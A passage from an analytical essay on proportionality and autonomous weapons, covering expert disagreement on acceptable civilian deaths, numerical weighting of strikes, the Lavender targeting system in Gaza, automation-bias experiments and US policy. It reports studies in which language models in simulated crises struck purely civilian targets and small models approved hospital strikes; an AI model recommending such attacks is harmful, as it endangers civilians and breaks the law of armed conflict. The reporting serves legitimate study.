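
Statman and colleagues set a fairly lenient standard for agreement: the range spanned by the middle half of a group's answers should be no wider than the group's median answer. Every expert group failed this standard for both targets. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of range to median of 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers did worst, with 5.43 for the same target. Combat experience made no real difference among the officers, and neither did field of study among the academics. But Americans in both groups tended to accept more deaths and to disagree more with one another than non-Americans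 did.

The experts did better in other respects. Individual academics and officers tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, but the public did not reliably do so. The researchers began by asking some participants about an attack that would kill exactly 30 civilians. Seeing this number influenced the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect on the officers, which is somewhat reassuring about commanders who work with a known threshold.

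The journal version, *Unreliable Protection* by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), concludes that the results cast doubt on how well the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who responded to the study, points out that some of the disagreement may have been over how much the attack would achieve. A real commander would know much more about the headquarters than participants could learn from the experiment's short description. But Kremnitzer also blames the rule's vagueness and conflicting moral intuitions, which better intelligence would not remove.

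Another law professor, Amichai Cohen, thinks the study focuses on the wrong way to protect civilians. In *Study Reveals*, a summary by the Israel Democracy Institute, he says that applying the rule should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. In his response to the study, he adds that international courts have never convicted anyone solely because the number of deaths was excessive. In the few convictions, the accused had also failed to take precautions. Cohen's view fits how people apply the rule in practice, but it doesn't settle whether a commander who has taken every precaution and still expects 20 deaths may attack.

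### Two ways for a machine to apply the rule

The lawyer Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to make the judgement. He argues that weapons may one day carry out that analysis as well as people or better. The ICRC holds that people must make the judgement.

Jensen's argument works best for the parts of the analysis that someone can check. Investigators can count the dead after a strike and compare the total with the forecast, so an army could find out whether software predicts civilian deaths better than its analysts do. Nobody can check in this way whether 20 deaths were excessive. If experts' answers differ by a factor of ten, it is unclear what it would mean for software to do as well as people. Software might be more consistent than the academics, and might not be influenced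 by an irrelevant number as they were, but its answers could still be wrong.

A machine could apply the rule by learning to make such judgements itself, as large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) appear to do when someone asks them for advice. Or it could calculate using values that people have set.

Researchers have begun to test the first approach. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from a fixed list of 30 actions. All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets. Llama did so in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7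 in the last five.

The study scored how much harm the models accepted but not what each strike would gain, which is the other half of the proportionality rule. Drinkall also warns that half of the available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and that each death toll came from only three historical cases. The study had no human comparison group.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), a more demanding test, gave nine models 136 situations based on conflicts since 1945 and scored how often their recommendations complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored lowest, at 31 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. The strongest models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several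 competing objectives. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

The small models matter because a weapon that has lost contact can use only its onboard computer. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B to make it run faster, its score fell to 7.5 percent, and it still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026, but large models in data centres will probably continue to outperform small ones on drones.

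*WARBENCH* also shows how hard it is to grade such judgements. Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, and three of the nine AI models under test used it to mark the answers. A high score therefore means that a model agreed with these three experts. Given the disagreement Statman and colleagues found, three other experts might have written a checklist that ranked the models differently.

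Other tests are easier. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025) examines whether models refuse plainly unlawful requests, but a model that refuses to help with a massacre may still be a poor judge of whether six deaths are too many. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

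### A choice between two strikes

The second approach requires people to say in advance how much success is worth and how much each death counts against it. The following example is invented. Software must choose between two ways of attacking the same target:

- Strike A has a 95 percent chance of success and 6 expected civilian deaths.
- Strike B has an 80 percent chance of success and 1 expected civilian death.

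Let V be the value of success and w the weight given to each death. The software multiplies V by the chance of success and subtracts w for each expected death. Strike A scores 0.95V − 6w, and strike B scores 0.80V − w. The software therefore prefers A only if

0.15V > 5w

which means that V must be more than about 33 times w. Strike A adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success and costs five more lives, and the calculation cannot say whether that is worthwhile until somebody has set V and w. Whoever sets them has in effect made the choice, even if they never hear about this target.

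The answers in Statman and colleagues' experiment show how much this depends on the person. Suppose an officer would accept at most 50 deaths to be certain of destroying the headquarters. Taken literally, this means success is worth 50 deaths, so V = 50w. The table applies several such values to the two strikes, with w set to 1.

| Value of success (V) | Whose answer it matches | Score of A | Score of B | Software picks |
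|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's; a trivial target | −5.05 | −0.2 | Neither |
| 30 | An officer at the lower end of the middle half | 22.5 | 23 | B |
| 50 | The median officer | 41.5 | 39 | A |
| 125 | The median academic | 112.75 | 99 | A |

So two officers with ordinary views would get different strikes from the same software and intelligence. The result also depends on the estimated number of deaths. If strike A would really kill nine people, its score at V = 50 should be 38.5, and the software should have picked B.

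A threshold applies whatever the values of V and w. If strikes with more than five expected deaths need higher approval, strike A has to go to a more senior officer, who may still approve it. But an autonomous weapon that has lost contact can't request approval, so the threshold has to become an outright limit, and the weapon must choose strike B or do nothing. Some such limit is important because the scoring rule alone, at V = 125, would let the software approve strike A with as many as 118 expected deaths if it were the only option.

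The best choice also depends on which options are considered. If the force can carry out strike B, check the result, and strike again if it failed, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, because the second strike is needed only one time in five. This plan is more likely to succeed than strike A and has fewer expected deaths, so it is better however the two are weighted. These figures assume that the target will still be there, that a second attack endangers as many people as the first, and that one failure does not make another more likely. Software that compares only A and B will never suggest this plan, but a planner obliged to minimise civilian harm should look for it.

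### Omand's weights

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants commanders to set values of this kind openly. In 2014 he chaired a commission on drones that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Advances in AI have since changed his mind. In *Drone warfare with a moral code* (Engelsberg Ideas), adapted from a talk in June 2026, he lists the questions a person must consider before an attack, including how reliable the identification is, how many civilians may die, whether there is a less harmful alternative and whether there is time to wait.

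Omand calls these "weighted trade-offs between competing values". He argues that a trained AI system could make them using weights that commanders have assigned and can change as they change rules of engagement. The system would record the weights so investigators could examine them later, and the commander who set them would answer for a wrongful death. He thinks this is easier to scrutinise than a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire.

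In the example, such a record would show that someone had set V at 50w, and an inquiry could ask who did so and why. Soldiers rarely have to state how many deaths they think a target is worth, and the experiment suggests that commanders might be surprised by one another's answers. Stating the numbers in advance would also let a government notice if two of its commanders were applying very different standards.

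But Omand moves between two kinds of system, one with explicit weights that commanders assign and one with moral reasoning that people have "encoded in advance" through training. A commander can read an explicit weight in a settings file, but the trade-offs that a large model has learned from examples are spread over billions of internal values, and the model may not follow a number it is given. The log could then show V = 50w while the system behaved as if V were 200w. The log alone would not reveal this mismatch, but testers could look for it by giving the system many choices like A and B and finding the point at which its choice changes.

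The weights also matter least in Omand's most urgent examples. He imagines a warship in the Strait of Hormuz with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. There may be no civilians nearby at sea, so w hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal in a crowded city, which Omand regards as a much harder case. Carey, in the Lieber Institute article that proposed maps for autonomy, treats Omand's weights as only part of a solution, for the same reason that he doubts fixed settings would suit drone swarms.

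### Can anyone fix the rate in advance?

Critics doubt that any commander could choose the right values. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers behind the experiment, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody can name the "coefficient" that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths. He and his colleagues had hoped that experts could help find it, but the experts could not. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper by three of the researchers, suggests approaching the proportionality rule through virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. That approach would be even harder to express as a weight.

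Military value also changes with the situation. A bridge may be vital while an enemy column is approaching it and almost worthless an hour after the column has crossed. A commander could write a rule that lowers V once the column has passed, but would have to foresee every change that matters. The argument from context therefore applies to the value of the target as well as to the identity of the people near it.

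Some critics fear that numbers would replace judgement even if a person made the final decision. A 2025 paper from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, warns that decision-support tools may reduce proportionality to a computation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War and warns that it can make civilian harm seem normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that the protection of civilians will gradually weaken if states treat probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment. These predictions about how people will behave seem plausible, but they don't show that commanders who weigh lives without numbers protect civilians better.

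As a partial solution, Kremnitzer suggests translating military advantage into lives wherever possible, by asking how many people on both sides the attack would save. If destroying the headquarters would probably save 100 soldiers, the commander can at least compare lives saved with lives lost. Someone must still decide whether a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's, and must forecast how one strike would affect a whole battle. Kremnitzer warns that armies tend to exaggerate the advantage they expect. He proposes checking the judgment without a formula, by asking how many of one's own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar gain.

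Defenders of weights can reply that armies already come close to fixing a rate. A commander who approves a strike expected to kill 10 civilians, but refuses a similar one expected to kill 40, has valued the target at somewhere between 10 and 40 civilian deaths. Thresholds put part of this judgment in writing. A single threshold, like the 30 in Iraq, is far from an exchange rate because it is the same for a radio mast and a headquarters. But a force that sets a separate number for each kind of target, as journalists have reported of Israel in Gaza, has written down something very like V divided by w.

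This reply shows that Omand's proposal departs less from existing practice than it first appears to. It doesn't show that the practice is right, and someone who objects to weights can object to such lists for the same reason. Commanders and software can also treat strikes below the number differently. A commander with a threshold of 30 may still refuse a strike expected to kill two people, perhaps because the target will be alone on an open road tomorrow. Software with V set at 50w would approve the strike unless its options included waiting until tomorrow.

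## What human approval is worth when targets come fast

A commander can refuse a bad strike only after looking at it closely enough to see what is wrong. Critics of autonomous weapons want a person to approve each attack on people, and defenders of the approved process want people to approve the target lists and the launches. Both groups assume that whoever approves a target has used some judgement.

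Israel's bombing of Gaza is the best-known test of this assumption. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with one of the most intense air campaigns of the century. Software proposed many of the targets, and officers approved them.

### How Lavender produced targets

The fullest account comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It rests mainly on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously and had used AI to generate targets during the war. By their account, the army attacked suspected low-ranking militants in these steps:

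1. Engineers trained a program called Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers set a cut-off score, and anyone above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.
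5. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home.
6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. Four of the six officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people, though the army did not attack all of them.

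The officers said the army approved this use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about the person's link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. After that, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

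If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people with no link to Hamas. The true figure could be higher, because the sample measured accuracy at one cut-off score and officers kept changing the cut-off. B. said that on days with too few targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A link to Hamas is also a looser test than membership of its armed wing, which would make someone a lawful target.

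The check on the target's sex could catch very few of these mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 names, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 8.2 percent. B. said that most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Someone listening only for a male voice would not notice that.

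Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought republished, also describes how the army estimated the number of civilians in a house. Software took the house's prewar number of residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived counted as holding five, even if several displaced families had moved in. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had left with his family and two other families were inside.

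### The limits on civilian deaths

The reported limits depended on the target's rank and changed during the war.

| Target | Civilian deaths allowed per strike | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant, first weeks | 15 or 20 | Two officers, to Abraham |
| Low-ranking militant, for a time after the first week | 5, later raised again | One officer, to Abraham |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on some occasions | Officers, to Abraham |
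| Commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade | About 300 | One officer, to Abraham |

The highest figures are what officers said the army had authorised, and actual deaths could be lower or higher. For comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero.

The figure of 20 has stronger evidence. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. From November 2023 the IDF halved the limit for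 strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed and said it had continued to follow the law.

### What the IDF denies and what later reporting supports

The IDF told the Guardian in a statement that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to verify every target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the civilian harm. It also denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one.

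This last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of an Israeli military AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. Abraham obtained footage in which the officer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. The officer also said that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts partly agree, since software does the first sorting in both. They differ mainly over what the analysts did next.

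In December 2024 The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people, reported that vetting a target could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a prediction from Lavender needed support from two pieces of intelligence gathered by people, but two of the newspaper's sources said the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

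Kingsley likewise reports that checks differed between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said other units treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient confirmation. The IDF denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing The Washington Post. But the newspaper's evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that 20-second checks were not universal. One of its sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account.

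Nobody outside the IDF knows how many strikes followed a 20-second check rather than a thorough one. The six officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly did not approve Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the IDF put speed ahead of accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the IDF's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

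### A process that people had approved

If the officers' account is right, people approved nearly every part of this process. Lavender determined which names went on the list, but the rules came from commanders. They made every member of the armed wings a target regardless of rank, accepted a program that was wrong one time in ten, set the limits on civilian deaths, and chose to attack men at home with their families.

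Defenders of the approved process can therefore say who should answer for the deaths, because commanders who knew the error rate and removed the checks cannot blame the program. But the case also shows that a process can be careless even when humans approve it. Roorda asked whether the person who makes the central decision can reasonably expect lawful effects. A commander can hardly expect them when one target in ten is likely to be the wrong person and no check would find most of these errors. The reported process would also have broken the IDF's own rule that analysts must verify each target independently.

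Commanders also approved a method without deciding how widely junior officers would use it. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Target lists were also growing much faster. A former chief of staff quoted by The Washington Post said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day.

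The case is just as awkward for people who want a human to approve each target, because the officers say a human approved each one. A rule that requires only approval would have permitted the 20-second check. Critics of autonomous weapons need a standard for how that person decides, including what evidence they must examine and whether they are free to refuse.

B.'s defence of Lavender resembles Arkin's case for machines. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The program may be more reliable than such a soldier, but showing that would require a comparison, and the army's reported sample measured only the program. Nobody has published the error rate of analysts working without Lavender in the same weeks.

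### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might explain some of this. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024) tested it in two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare. Each participant saw eight aerial images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had unlimited time to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

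A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
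| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell because participants were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them at random. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9 percent of the time for a humanoid robot and 65.1 percent for a plain machine that communicated through a text box.

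Participants had some reason to defer. The image contained no clue to the answer when it reappeared, so they had only a shaky memory to rely on, and those who deferred had been less confident to begin with. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting and that future studies should include people with military or police experience. The result is still a warning about cases in which an analyst has little evidence apart from the software's recommendation.

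Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task with more to check. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to look at an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

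People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an analyst less careful. The evidence on experts is probably weak, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

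In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

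These rates are not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 percent in Holbrook's experiments, though they look far better. Holbrook counted reversals only when the robot disagreed with the participant. Judging by its number of trials, the West Point study seems to have also counted trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to reverse. The cadets could also check the aircraft against a guide. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure may be too high, because it may include participants who kept an answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

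The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they did not (4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a commander who announces that a program is 90 percent accurate may lead analysts to question it less.

Soldiers may be more sceptical of a machine's moral advice than of its ability to recognise objects. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following its advice blindly. But people can be influenced without noticing, so their explanations are weaker evidence than a count of how often they changed their answers.

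None of these experiments reproduces weeks of work with a program that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Similarly, B. said that officers checked Lavender's output more carefully at first, but checked only the target's sex after finding that the program was mostly right.

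Soldiers can also approve targets without real scrutiny because of their instructions rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation's standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the organisation is at fault. The officers in Gaza said they had been told, in effect, to treat Lavender's output as an order. Better training in how to question software would not have helped them much if their superiors did not want it questioned.

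### More targets from the same staff

Other armed forces also want to strike faster. In *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025), Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, proposes raising NATO's targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding staff. NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and Hart expects a war against a major power to require hundreds. His proposal is not a NATO plan. He also advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his design would need a great deal of it.

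Suppose a staff spends 500 working hours on 25 targets, or 20 hours on each. If the same staff had 250 targets in that time, each would get two hours. That might be enough if software has taken over the slow work of collecting and matching data, and people spend the two hours judging the result. But there will be pressure to cut human time further. Hart wants commanders, lawyers and politicians to become comfortable with limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement in lethal force. He would keep central control of strategic targets but let machines attack targets such as enemy artillery faster than people can decide.

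The United States already uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Citing Bloomberg, they also write that the US military used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that AI helped it attack thousands of targets in a short time.

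This shows that the process became faster, but not that the approvals became careless. Time saved on moving information between computers could leave commanders more time to think. To find out whether it did, investigators would need to know how long people spent on each target, how many they rejected, and how many strikes hit the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues do not give these figures for Iran.

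At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). In Britain, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control under the government's plans and criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot tell whether faster approvals are letting more mistakes through.

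### Minimum review times

The most obvious remedy is to make people spend longer reviewing each target. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in Israel's target centre early in the war. The table shows how long they would have needed to review 37,000 names if each soldier had spent eight hours a day on nothing else.

| Time per target | Total hours | Time needed by 300 people |
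|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 40 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | Less than a day |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | About 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | About 77 days |

The real centre would have needed longer, because not all its staff were analysts and they also had to vet buildings. Even so, half an hour for each name does not look impossible. It seems more likely that the army kept the checks so short because it chose to attack junior militants quickly than because the list was too long. One officer said as much to Abraham, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

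A minimum review time does not guarantee that analysts will use it well. Holbrook's participants had as long as they wanted and still deferred to a robot that gave random advice, because they could not learn anything new by looking at the image for longer. An analyst who can see only a name and a score is in much the same position. A minimum time therefore needs to be combined with a requirement for evidence, for example that the analyst confirm who is using the phone and state what else links that person to the armed wing.

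Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in a study about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. It might work better to lock the first answer and let any disagreement block the strike until somebody finds new evidence. Under that rule, even random advice could not persuade anyone to attack, although it would block many lawful attacks.

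### Second checks and caps

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 30 percent of wrong targets, one reviewer lets through 30 of every 100, and two fully independent reviewers let through 9. But if both only listen for a male voice, they will approve the same wrongly marked men, and the second check is nearly worthless. The second reviewer should use a different source, such as recent surveillance of the house, and should not know what the first one decided.

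Israel had a rule of this kind, which required two pieces of human intelligence, and reportedly weakened it when the war began. If commanders can suspend a safeguard, they are likely to do so just when targets start to come fast. An army could make this harder by requiring a more senior officer to approve the change in writing and by setting a date for the old rule to return.

Caps on the number of approvals have a similar weakness. An analyst limited to four approvals an hour has an average of 15 minutes for each target, but could still approve all four in the first two minutes. A cap does at least remove the reward for hurrying. It would also conflict openly with the daily quotas for proposing targets that five Israeli officers described to Kingsley.

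An IDF order late on 8 October also capped the number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger each day at 500 in total, enough for 25 strikes that each risked 20. Military officials described the cap as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to reach. The army removed the cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

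Armies could also test analysts directly by planting files on known civilians among the real ones and counting how many the analysts reject, with a safeguard to prevent any attack on those civilians. An analyst who approves every planted file is not protecting anyone, however long each review takes. Commanders could also use the results to see how much faster a unit can work before its judgement gets worse, which none of the published experiments has measured.

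Some threats leave no time for useful review. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and Hart makes a similar claim about enemy artillery. If the person approving an attack has no time to refuse it and no evidence except what the software provides, the army should treat the whole arrangement as an autonomous weapon and limit its targets, area and duration. Keeping someone to approve each attack would add no protection, and might persuade commanders that the limits were unnecessary.

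## Where current rules place the decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A legal adviser asked whether a commander may launch one to attack "any tank in this box until noon" therefore has to rely on the general law of war and their own government's policy. Nearly all governments and UN negotiators want a person to decide something before such a weapon kills. But their texts mostly don't specify whether one decision at launch is enough or whether someone must decide again once the weapon has found a tank.

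### The American directive

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. The Congressional Research Service cites the government's explanation that human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make all of those decisions before launch.

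Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. These officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the full review, provided an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets, are also exempt, unless they start choosing new targets when the radio link fails. This condition matters because jamming is a reason to build a drone that a pilot flies until the enemy cuts the link, and that then selects its own targets. Weapons that select people as targets also need the full review, but the directive does not forbid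 them.

The Pentagon must also test weapons under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat them, and retest them after significant changes. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

These rules do not create a general duty to approve each attack, although a force's rules of engagement may add one. The search for tanks could therefore go ahead if the weapon has passed its review and the commander has good reason to expect lawful results. This is close to Roorda's view that a well-informed decision at launch is enough. The reviewers decide what kind of weapon the force may have and for what purposes, and the commander decides whether to use it in a particular area at a particular time. The weakness is the word "appropriate", because an officer or a critic could hardly prove whether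 a level of judgement was appropriate unless somebody had set a more specific standard for that weapon.

### The order to revise it

The directive is a policy, so the government can change it without passing a law. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to it through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to finish the update and must review the directive every year after that.

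Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reported that the update to the directive was still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. A 2023 law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the public might find out later. For now, outsiders can judge American policy only by the 2023 version.

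The memorandum gives few clues about what the update will contain. It calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", but does not mention human approval of individual attacks. It also requires all AI that the military adopts to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". A tank hunter that has lost contact with its commander would not meet a strict reading of this requirement. But the requirement covers everything from office software to weapons, and the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up adoption, so it probably does not ban such weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thinks the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

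Analysts disagree about what the update should do. Just Security wants tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would go further and argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted this, programs that build target lists might have to pass the same review and tests as a loitering munition. The change would address Ekelhof's worry that software can shape a strike long before a commander sees the target.

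### Whether a supplier can set limits

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether companies may restrict autonomous killing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

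The two sides disagreed about who sets the policy, not who approves a particular strike, and the Pentagon had a reasonable case that an elected government should set it. A military also cannot base its plans on a weapon that its supplier might switch off during a war. But declining to sell a product for a certain use does not put a company in command, and the company may know better than its customer how the product fails. Amodei's objection was weaker than the dignity argument because it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

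NSPM-11 supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

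OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in the same month. The agreement bars the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends on those rules, and the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to control each attack.

### Congress and the new command

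Congress could write a stricter rule into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would require human authorisation before the Pentagon kills with an autonomous weapon. Such a rule has to specify whether a person must approve each target or only the search as a whole. If approving the search is enough, the tank hunter complies and the law adds little to the directive. If each target needs approval, the tank hunter cannot operate without a communications link.

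A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July. Both houses must still pass the same text before the rules can become law.

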